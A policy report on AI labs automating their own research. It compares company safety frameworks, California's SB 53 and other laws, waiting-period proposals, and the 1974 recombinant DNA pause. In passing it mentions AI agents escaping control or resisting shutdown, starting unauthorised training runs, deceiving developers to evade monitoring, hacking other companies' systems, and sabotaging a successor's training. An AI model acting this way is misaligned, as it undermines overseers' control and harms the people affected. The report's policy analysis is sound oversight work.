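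On November 29, Google DeepMind's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited self-improvement with the lab's recent leap in capabilities and its faster releases. In *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها* (Morris, 2026), a Financial Times interview published in Arabic, he also said that Google would not give up human oversight entirely, for fear of losing control of a superintelligence. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that AI systems were helping scientists design, train and debug successor systems.

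Ten days earlier, on the company's podcast, Kavukcuoglu had said that agents already controlled part of the computing power for developing the next Gemini models and used it to run experiments. He thought a full self-improvement loop without people was still far off. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026), Google did not disclose how much computing power the agents controlled or how much of Gemini's improvement came from automated research.

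These statements fit the first half of the acceleration level, since Google has used AI to speed up AI development. They are weaker evidence for the second half, a substantial acceleration in progress. Google released four Gemini 4 models in about two months, but it had tuned them for different balances of speed and depth, so they don't amount to four advances. Kavukcuoglu also gave Morris a more ordinary explanation. He said the lab had worked out six or seven months earlier which investments it needed, and that its choices were right and produced results one by one. As the head of a lab that has just caught up with its rivals, he also has reason to make its methods sound advanced.

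Google could settle much of this by publishing the share of its experimental computing power used by agents over time, along with a measure of progress. METR used similar internal data to estimate the acceleration at Anthropic. If Google then declared that it had reached the level, it would need a safety case for release and high-risk internal use, and security it considered adequate, but it would not have to stop training.

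The promise to keep some human oversight is even less demanding. A single manager who approved a research plan each month would be providing oversight in some sense, even if the agents designed and ran every experiment.

Kavukcuoglu's appointment also shows how little a personal endorsement can bind a company. He replaced Demis Hassabis in August, when Hassabis became Google DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Jeff Dean left Google after the reshuffle. Hassabis and Dean had both endorsed the Asilomar principle on self-improvement, but neither now runs Google DeepMind, which is automating its research.

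### What the other frameworks cover

Six of the frameworks in METR's December 2025 survey covered automated research. They belonged to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models. The table compares Google's 2026 text with the other large companies' policies as they stood in the survey.

| Company | Threshold for automated research? | What it triggers | May the company proceed regardless? |
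|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Yes, two levels | Recommended security, and a safety case before release or high-risk internal use | It may continue training if it judges security adequate |
| Microsoft | Yes, as part of "advanced autonomy" | Safeguards that depend on a rating from low to critical | The policy has conditions for halting both deployment and development |
| Amazon | Yes | "Appropriate safeguards" | The policy has conditions for halting deployment, but none for development |
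| Meta | No, only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks | Nothing | Yes, because its promise to stop development covers other risks |
| xAI | No, though it covers loss of control | Nothing specific to research | Yes, and it has no conditions for halting development |
| Chinese companies | None had a framework in the survey | Nothing | Yes |

Meta promised to "stop development" of a model that reached its critical threshold if the company couldn't reduce the risk. This promise is firmer than Google's rule, but it doesn't cover the automation of AI research, so a model could take over all of Meta's AI research without triggering it.

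xAI's main concerns are malicious use and loss of control, according to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). Loss of control could cover a research agent that escapes or resists shutdown. It is less likely to cover an obedient agent that makes research three times as fast as the staff can follow, although that could also end with people losing control.

Microsoft's and Amazon's policies come closer to those of the leading labs, but Amazon's wording, "appropriate safeguards", leaves the company to decide almost everything later. Microsoft uses qualitative thresholds, which it defends as more flexible while the science of testing is still new. That is reasonable, but outsiders would struggle to show that Microsoft had crossed one.

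### The bare minimum

In spring 2025, 20 researchers and policy experts from several countries held a two-day workshop on automated research and produced *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, which sets out two thresholds and recommends four safeguards. The thresholds were meant to help people agree on the danger, and they are not binding. Contributors included staff from Shanghai AI Lab, Fudan University and Tsinghua University, so some Chinese researchers shared the concern even though METR's survey included no framework from a Chinese company.

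A lab crosses the first threshold when giving up its AI agents would cost it more productivity than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. If agents make staff p times as productive, giving them up loses a share of output equal to

1 − 1/p

If output rises in proportion to staff, laying off half the staff would cut output by about half, so the lab crosses the threshold when p passes 2. Kwa estimates p at about 2 to 2.5 for Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026, which implies a loss of 50% to 60%, at or just past the threshold. By this definition, Anthropic may have automated "most" of its research and engineering months before it told investors that it had met its own threshold.

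Two of the recommended safeguards should be in place by then. The first is that developers fully understand how they train and test their systems and why they consider them safe, without relying on AI to assess the safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust it. A safety case under Google's framework would require some of this understanding, but the framework doesn't limit how much of the case an AI system could write.

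Developers also need tools to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for instance by starting an unauthorised training run. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for flagged activity and Anthropic's plan to search its development logs come close to meeting this need. Google lists monitoring among the measures it may choose.

Agents cross the second, more extreme threshold when they could improve AI to catastrophic capabilities within about a year. They would have to do this with help from only a handful of people with general technical skills and less than 100 times the computing power of a leading training run. By that point, developers should rapidly tell their governments about catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models they use only internally.

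Google's commitment on disclosure is much weaker. The company "aims" to share information with governments if a model at a critical level poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. If Google believed its own safeguards had dealt with the risk, this rule would give it no reason to tell anyone.

The last recommendation is security strong enough to stop well-funded attackers, malicious insiders and the AI systems themselves from stealing critical software. Google's level 4 security for the automation level comes closest to this, and is a clearer goal than Anthropic's current policy provides. But Google makes it conditional on the whole field adopting it. Most of the recommended safeguards need more than two years of preparation, according to the paper, so even a lab that started when the paper came out would still be working on them in early 2027.

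### Documents spread faster than restraint

The best evidence for a race to the top is the number of frameworks, which grew from one in September 2023 to twelve by the end of 2025. Google's framework refers readers to Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies in a footnote on the wider discussion that informed it, so Google knew its rivals' work.

Other influences make it hard to credit Anthropic with all of this. METR introduced the idea in 2023, before any company had tried it. Google published its first version on May 17, 2024, days before the Seoul summit, and may have been preparing for it. The summit's deadline probably hurried Meta, Microsoft and Amazon as well. Anthropic still made the idea look practical by going first, which probably made it easier for governments to ask the others to follow.

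The content of the frameworks spread less evenly. Of the three companies that published one in February 2025, Microsoft and Amazon covered automated research, as the leading labs had, but Meta did not. Apparently, a company that wanted to look responsible could publish a framework and omit the part that might restrict its own research.

Escape clauses spread too. OpenAI added a competitor clause six months after Anthropic broadened its own, and by April 2026 Google's security rules allowed it to match its rivals. The companies may have adopted these clauses independently, since every lab faces the same competition. But the clauses suggest that companies use each other's policies to justify loosening their own, as well as to improve them. The AI Safety Index found that all three had weakened earlier promises to pause.

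Google's framework also contradicts part of the reasoning behind the race to the top. It describes its recommended security levels as "of limited social utility" unless the entire field applies them. This is a fair point about theft, because thieves who can't steal Google's model may steal an equally good one elsewhere. It is much less convincing for sabotage, because if a Gemini model tampered with its successor's training, better monitoring at Google would help regardless of what Anthropic or OpenAI did.

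Safety practices have spread between companies in at least one area. In July 2025, two months after Anthropic added its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology and added safeguards of its own. OpenAI might have done this anyway under its own framework, since the two companies' models were reaching similar abilities at about the same time. Even so, OpenAI matched Anthropic with working safeguards and not only a written policy.

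Nothing comparable has happened with limits on automated research. Anthropic announced its delayed training run and 14-day wait on November 30, a day after Kavukcuoglu credited self-improvement for Google's faster releases. A few days is too short to expect rivals to respond. But the pressure on Google that year had mostly worked against such limits. In August the research firm SemiAnalysis had written that Google DeepMind was no longer a leading lab, and Gemini researchers told Morris that they had posted the report at their desks as motivation. Kavukcuoglu described reaching artificial general intelligence first as the company's constant guiding goal.

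The race to the top works best when outsiders can tell careful companies from careless ones. Customers notice when a chatbot refuses to help with a weapon, and journalists noticed when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. But neither group can see how long a lab waits before a new model starts work on its successor. A company that skips the wait gains time on its rivals and loses little reputation, unless someone inside the lab can report what it did.

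## Laws that hold companies to their own policies

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. A developer that ignores its own framework risks a fine as well as its reputation. But the law lets developers decide what their frameworks require and when to change them.

### How SB 53 works

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) applies its strictest rules to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, responds to test results, and manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models.

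California's legislators based the law on what companies already did. They wrote in it that the major developers had voluntarily made frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported enough. Anthropic endorsed the bill because it would "formalize practices" that it and many rivals already followed. Holden Karnofsky had wanted voluntary policies to give regulators tested rules to copy, and California's legislators did copy them. For companies that already had frameworks, the law mainly makes those frameworks harder to ignore.

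The rule most relevant to automated research requires a company to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models the company uses internally. The company must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests, so only the state can learn from them.

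SB 53 doesn't mention automated research. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. This definition could cover a research agent that evaded control, but it would not cover one that tripled the pace of research while doing as instructed, even if nobody at the company could follow its work.

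In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, found that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's similar law requires any disclosure specific to automated research. They add that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose that its models had hacked into other companies' systems. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Companies must also report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk.

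The computing threshold leaves another gap. Jared Kaplan has said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below it. A company that has trained one larger model remains a large frontier developer, but the law requires its framework to cover only the models above the threshold. A lab could therefore do much of its research with a model that the law doesn't require it to assess. California's Department of Technology must review the definition by January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

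The fine for a violation is at most $1 million, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine is 0.2% of that revenue. This would hardly persuade a lab to delay a valuable model, but a public lawsuit accusing the lab of breaking its own safety policy might worry it more.

SB 53 also bars companies from punishing some whistleblowers who report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager who can deal with it. These protections cover only staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who builds research agents might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. They also don't cover reports to outside evaluators, such as the contact with METR that Tomek Korbak said led to his dismissal from OpenAI.

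### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers replaced much of the original text with text from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. They dropped outside audits and whistleblower protection but kept a duty to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a company's first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

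The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary and helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Safety chapter of the EU code |
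|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations | Same as California | Models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
| Automated research | Not mentioned, though rules on internal use and loss of control may apply | No specific disclosure | A possible cause of loss of control, which signatories must assess |
| Changes to the framework | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | Same basic duty as California | Record how and why the text changed, and send it to the EU's AI Office within five working days |
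| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU code comes closest to regulating automated research. Signatories must assess the risk of losing control of a model, and the code lists self-improvement and the autonomous creation of other AI systems among the possible causes. They may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This condition resembles the duty Anthropic dropped from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, seven months after it agreed to sign the code.

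Even so, the code wouldn't necessarily stop a lab from automating its research, because each company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable. The AI Act also applies mainly to models that companies put on the EU market, so it may not cover a research model that never leaves the lab. The European Commission has only had the power to fine model developers since August 2026, so there has been little time to test the system.

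### A duty that the company can rewrite

The main weakness of SB 53 is that a company can change the framework it has to follow. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law doesn't define the term. Nobody has to approve the change, and the new text may be weaker than the old one. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose about managing risk.

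Suppose SB 53 applied to Tarn, the imaginary company that raised its threshold for an outside review and then used a model that would have needed one under the old threshold. Skipping the review would have broken the law if Tarn hadn't changed its policy first. Because it had, skipping the review would have been legal as long as Tarn published a justification for the change within 30 days. The public could have spent most of that month reading a rule that no longer applied.

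The EU code is somewhat stricter, because it requires a framework to be "state-of-the-art". A company that removed a safeguard its rivals still used would have trouble meeting that standard. But if all the leading companies loosened their policies together, the standard might become weaker too.

SB 53 still makes it harder for a company to quietly abandon a clear rule. For example, the state could now sue if OpenAI ignored its rule to halt development at the Critical level for self-improvement. That protection lasts only until OpenAI changes the rule, and the company is already rewriting its framework.

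The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because the state can't fine a lab for missing a target the lab never set. A lawyer reviewing a draft framework would probably prefer "appropriate safeguards" to a test score and a deadline. SB 53 could therefore make frameworks vaguer even as it makes companies follow them more closely.

### Anthropic's separate framework

Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53. The company says the framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and the risks of AI sabotage and loss of control. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is in a separate document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company treats as its voluntary policy.

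Anthropic wants to keep its voluntary policy focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, "rather than expand it to address every obligation we face". It uses separate documents where the law requires something more or different. This is sensible, since a policy written for every regulator would be long and hard to follow.

Having a separate compliance framework also gives Anthropic more freedom to change its voluntary policy. In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic removed its pause commitment from the Responsible Scaling Policy. Because of the separate framework, it could argue that the removal did not affect its legal duties. It could make the same argument about the research threshold it met in November.

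The Attorney General might still treat Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a framework under SB 53, since it arguably fits the law's definition of "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks. The law also bars companies from making materially misleading statements, in any document, about how they manage such risks. So Anthropic's separate framework may protect its right to rewrite the voluntary policy, but wouldn't protect the company if it misled the public about following that policy.

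### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that its own Preparedness Framework required (Fortune, 2026). These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

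OpenAI denied breaking its framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". According to Fortune, the company had said in the model's safety report that the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy.

A company can reasonably clarify a badly written rule, but OpenAI explained its narrower reading in a report released with the model, so anyone relying on the framework alone could have expected the stricter rule. If the Attorney General took up the case, a court would have to decide how much freedom a company has to interpret its own text. Companies would gain more from ambiguous wording if courts gave them more of that freedom.

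The complaint wasn't about self-improvement, although the model had contributed to its own development. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* quotes OpenAI's announcement, which described staff using early versions to improve the training of later ones. Yet OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) rated the model below High for self-improvement, so the rules for that risk didn't apply. The rating may well have been right, since helping engineers with training is far from replacing them. But it shows that a model can help build itself without triggering any duty for the lab that SB 53 would enforce.

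### The export-control order of June 2026

The federal government can act much faster than a state court. On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including foreign nationals who worked for Anthropic, could access its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls on AI models unprecedented. Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the same day it received the letter. The department later allowed access for selected partners, then lifted the controls on June 30. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on July 1.

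The government didn't publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to the German broadcaster DW.

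These measures don't appear to have been aimed at self-improvement. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) explains that officials were concerned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could misuse advanced models. The order restricted who could use the models but not what they could use them for, so American staff at Anthropic could have kept using Mythos to design its successor.

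Because the order covered foreign employees, though, it affected work inside the company more directly than SB 53 does. It may have slowed some of Anthropic's research for almost three weeks, though nobody intended this. The episode shows that a government can force a leading lab to change its conduct overnight. It offers little guidance on how to limit automated research, because the order had no published threshold, public explanation or stated test for lifting the controls.

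### Proposals for limits on automated research

Fist and colleagues describe several bills in Congress that deal with internal use more directly. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require reports on internal models that have shown they can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. Of these bills, it refers to automated research most directly, but it applies only if the model accelerates or automates research "when unprompted", and a company could argue that its research agents always act on instructions.

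Reporting alone wouldn't slow labs down, so Fist and colleagues also propose "conditional pacing". The government would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a lab exceeded a threshold, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff to safer work, such as applications of existing models, safety research or defences against attack. Fist and colleagues stress that capabilities could still improve much faster under this system than they do today.

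Conditional pacing has an advantage over a general slowdown, because people who disagree about how fast AI will improve can still agree on what to do if it improves very fast. It also addresses a problem that arose at OpenAI in August, when the company restricted one model and moved most of the freed computing power to others. But the proposal leaves the thresholds for later analysis and doesn't settle how strong the incentives should be. A subsidy for safety research might not persuade a lab to slow down if it expected to win the race by continuing.

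Dario Amodei's plan is firmer. In his November essay, Amodei proposed a federal law based on five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they start to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
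- Companies would have to admit embedded evaluators. Parekh (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, compares them to bank supervisors.
- Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
- Capability thresholds would block a more advanced model unless safety and security had improved to match.

Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). That is four to six times the 14-day wait Anthropic adopted for itself. The gap is consistent with his view that a company can accept more restraint if its rivals are under the same rule, and it roughly indicates how much restraint he thinks competition prevents.

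A waiting period limits how often a self-improvement loop can repeat. If each new model has to help build the next one, the greatest number of rounds in a year is

rounds per year = 365 / (waiting period + days needed to build the next model)

| Days needed to build the next model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 4 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2 |
| 30 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
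| 1 | 365 | 24 | 6 | 4 |

The wait is a well-designed precaution against a runaway loop because it barely slows labs while the danger is small and models take months to build, but would slow them a great deal if AI cut that time to days. However, it doesn't limit how much a model improves in each round. A lab might also release a series of models, each only slightly better than the last, and argue that none was "significantly" more capable.

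Safety research also complicates a waiting period. Parekh notes that Anthropic lets its staff use a new model for safety and security work during its own wait, and a law would probably need the same exception. But a better method of making a model follow instructions can also make it a better researcher. Somebody would have to decide which projects qualified, and only people inside the lab could see what the model was doing, so the waiting period would depend on the embedded evaluators.

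### The main objections

Many opponents worry about China. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. On that estimate, a 90-day delay could use up a quarter to a half of the lead. The actual loss would be smaller because work continues during the delay, but it would recur with each new model.

Amodei would try to preserve the United States' lead over China by blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, stopping Chinese companies from using data centres remotely, and protecting model weights and research secrets. He would also crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. If these measures worked, the United States could wait without losing its lead. Otherwise, it would have slowed its own companies and gained less safety than it had hoped.

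Advocates of pacing differ on whether to wait for an international agreement. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, although the group's long-term plan puts international coordination first. Doing so would at least give American regulators some experience before they asked other countries to adopt the same rules.

A slowdown would also delay benefits such as new medicines. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a collection of reactions by Zvi Mowshowitz, Dean Ball, a policy writer who signed the July letter on pacing, replied that most of the signatories he knew wanted a temporary slowdown, to a pace still "much faster than even today's rate". With a limit that high, patients would lose little compared with today's progress, but they might also get little protection if today's pace is already too fast to oversee.

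People who distrust the government worry about giving it the power to block models. Fist and colleagues want to avoid creating "a new regulatory apparatus likely to be misused", and the June order makes their concern understandable. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that Amodei accepts the risk but wants any decision to block a model to follow a defined process that would prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Such a process would take time, which could be a problem if a model posed an urgent danger.

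Amodei also has a commercial interest in the outcome. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes him calling a six-week delay "very substantial" when American labs are only a few months apart. A law would impose similar delays on Anthropic's competitors, so he could be acting out of concern, self-interest or both. But the plan would restrict Anthropic too, and its interest in the law doesn't weaken the argument for common rules.

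Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI regulation a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might cooperate. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so a weak federal law could leave the labs with fewer duties than they have now.

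## When biologists paused their own research

In July 1974, eleven scientists in the United States asked colleagues around the world to postpone two kinds of genetic experiment. No law required them to comply, and Congress never passed one, but by most accounts everyone did. The pause lasted about seven months. People who want AI companies to slow down often cite it as proof that researchers can restrain themselves.

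### The letter of July 1974

The experiments used recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study of what AI safety can learn from the episode, traces the worry about them to 1972. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer in animals to DNA from E. coli, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. An obvious next step was to put the combined DNA back into E. coli. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, warned that the bacterium might then carry cancer genes into people. Berg was annoyed, but he consulted colleagues and decided not to go ahead.

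Berg's student Janet Mertz gave up her part of the project too. Their restraint did little to slow anyone else. In the summer of 1973 John Morrow, another student in the lab, carried out a major gene-cloning experiment with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, using a much easier method. Biologists who heard about the method that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the Academy put Berg in charge of a committee. Cohen and Boyer joined it and signed its request for a pause, even though they had among the most to lose from one.

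The committee's letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. Type 1 would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. Type 2 would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The delay would last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules spreading. The letter also asked for an international meeting early the next year and guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research. A biologist could therefore tell which experiments to postpone, what would end the delay and roughly when.

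The committee asked only that scientists carefully weigh plans for a third type of experiment, which put animal DNA into bacteria. David Baltimore, one of the signatories, later explained that the case against these experiments was vaguer and that scientists would have been less willing to accept a firm request. Compliance was high partly because the committee asked only for what it thought scientists would accept.

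### Lifting the pause at Asilomar

The international meeting opened on February 24, 1975, at Asilomar, the conference centre that gave its name to the 2017 AI principles. About 150 scientists came, with a few lawyers and journalists, according to Greenfieldboyce (2025) of NPR. On the last evening Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained that scientists and their institutions could be liable if the research hurt anyone. Several participants remembered this as the moment when colleagues who had wanted no restrictions changed their minds.

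The conference agreed that most of the work should resume, with precautions matched to the estimated danger. Its report, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), sorted experiments as follows.

| Risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats; no eating or smoking |
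| Low | Joining DNA from microbes that don't normally exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth; safety cabinets for work that creates droplets |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals or birds into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps microbes in, and bacteria that grow poorly outside the lab |
| High | Making a very virulent bacterium resistant to more antibiotics | Airlocks, showers on leaving, and rigorously tested weakened bacteria |
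| Too high | Cloning toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous organisms | None good enough yet, so defer the experiment |

AI companies' safety frameworks follow the same idea when they match safeguards to what a model can do.

The weakened bacteria were the meeting's most useful contribution because they gave scientists a way to resume the work. The NIH guidelines that followed in the summer of 1976 included a grade of safety that required strains with only about a one in 100 million chance of a bacterium surviving outside the laboratory. These strains were less safe than people thought. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, told Grace that he and others later found that such strains could live on the contents of burst wild bacteria. This did no known harm because recombinant DNA turned out to pose little danger, and NIH gradually relaxed its rules.

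### Why did scientists comply?

The claim that everybody observed the moratorium comes mostly from people who organised it. Grace relies on later accounts by Berg and Maxine Singer, another organiser of the conference. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* also calls the moratorium "universally observed", the phrase Berg and Singer used. Nobody enforced the moratorium, and neither history cites an inspection or a survey of laboratories.

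Stanley Falkow, a microbiologist at the conference, is a somewhat more independent witness because he was angry that the organisers had overlooked much of his panel's work. In *The Lessons of Asilomar and the H5N1 “Affair”*, Falkow (2012) also wrote that scientists had observed the moratorium. He could have missed a secret experiment, but probably not widespread cheating.

The field was small, which the astronomer Martin Rees thinks made agreement easier. Many of its most eminent members had signed the letter. The request was narrow enough to leave biologists plenty of other work, although it significantly delayed some of their research. James Watson, who signed the letter and soon regretted it, recalled waiting a couple of years to do the experiments he wanted.

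Funding is the usual explanation for why biologists complied, and it fits the guidelines better than the moratorium. Baltimore recalled that NIH supplied more than 90% of research funding. Once NIH and some private funders made the guidelines a condition of grants, nearly every academic biologist had to follow them. No funder had attached such a condition to the moratorium. But eight days before the letter was published, NIH's director had publicly promised prompt action on the committee's recommendations, so anyone hoping for a grant had reason to be careful.

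### The uncertified plasmid

By early 1977 several groups wanted to be first to clone the gene for insulin, a valuable medicine. Axel Ullrich, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned it, but he used a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that carries a gene into bacteria) that NIH had not yet certified under the guidelines.

His laboratory head, William Rutter, discussed the problem with NIH's deputy director and recommended destroying the bacteria. Ullrich destroyed them on March 19. He then repeated the work with another plasmid, which NIH certified in April, although it was technically inferior and less safe than the first. At a press conference in May, Rutter and a colleague announced the result without mentioning the breach.

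The journal Science made the story public in October. The deputy director then remembered the call he had received in March. In November a Senate subcommittee questioned Rutter and Boyer step by step, and its chairman, Adlai Stevenson III, warned them that if regulation followed, they would have brought it on all their colleagues.

The rule had changed what the laboratory did, since Ullrich threw away a prize-winning result and started again. But the public heard nothing for seven months, and the official response was mild. NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, who was in charge of the guidelines, promised to demand a full report from the university. When members of the National Academy of Sciences considered calling for an inquiry, he urged them not to, fearing that senators would use it to attack the whole voluntary system. That fear gave him a reason to keep a violation quiet. Privately,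 he concluded that scientists' good behaviour wasn't enough and that the next version of the guidelines had to be tougher.

Private money caused a related problem that autumn. Boyer's laboratory had made bacteria produce a small human hormone without filing the agreement that the guidelines required. Nobody had sent NIH the agreement because Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded, had paid for the work.

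### Bird flu and the gene-edited twins

Biologists tried a pause again in 2012. Two groups had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Thirty-nine influenza researchers promised on January 20 to stop such work for 60 days while governments and the public discussed it. They extended the pause, and it lasted a year. In January 2013 the researchers announced that work could resume in countries that had settled their safety rules. Researchers in the United States or with American funding were to wait for the US government's decision.

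This is a rare case of a voluntary pause that lasted longer than promised. But the two groups had already done the experiments that caused the alarm, and both had NIH funding. The American government went further in October 2014, when it suspended funding for more than three years for research that might make influenza and two other respiratory viruses more dangerous.

Scientists had less success with human embryos. In 2015 Jennifer Doudna, who helped develop the gene-editing tool CRISPR, held a meeting in Napa, California. She modelled it on the 1975 conference, according to an article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. That December the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed.

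Distillations' *The CRISPR Babies* (2025) recounts how the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited human embryos and that twin girls had been born. Chinese investigators found that he had raised the money himself and deliberately avoided oversight, so the threat of losing a grant could hardly have stopped him. In the Berggruen Institute's *The humility of bioscientists*, Doudna says the government shut his laboratory, cancelled his funding and jailed him. The summit's statement didn't prevent the births, though it may have discouraged other scientists. One defector was enough to defeat the statement's purpose, whereas in 1974 one could only have embarrassed the moratorium's supporters.

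### The historians' objections

Much of the criticism of the 1975 conference concerns what its organisers left out. Baltimore told the opening session that it would not discuss the genetic engineering of people or the military use of the technology. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a social history of the controversy, complained that the conference also ignored commercial uses and concentrated on experiments that the participants wanted to do themselves. Berg and Baltimore defended the narrow agenda as the reason the meeting succeeded. They probably had a point, since participants would have been unlikely to agree on laboratory precautions if they had spent the four days arguing about eugenics and germ warfare. However, nobody later held a meeting of the same standing on the questions they had set aside.

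Krimsky also criticised the guest list because most participants came from fields that would gain from the research, few came from the health sciences, and none represented environmental interests. Roy Curtiss, a biologist who attended, told Greenfieldboyce that the scientists "were essentially evaluating their own work". Berg noticed that people readily saw the danger in other people's experiments but not in their own.

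Several participants wanted to head off legislation. Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers, repeatedly warned that if the meeting did nothing, the government would step in. Boyer later called the attempt at self-regulation self-serving. The organisers had planned to avoid a vote on their statement because they expected to lose, but participants insisted on one and the organisers won easily. Afterwards the organisers refused to publish the full report of Falkow's panel, in case it looked like a minority report.

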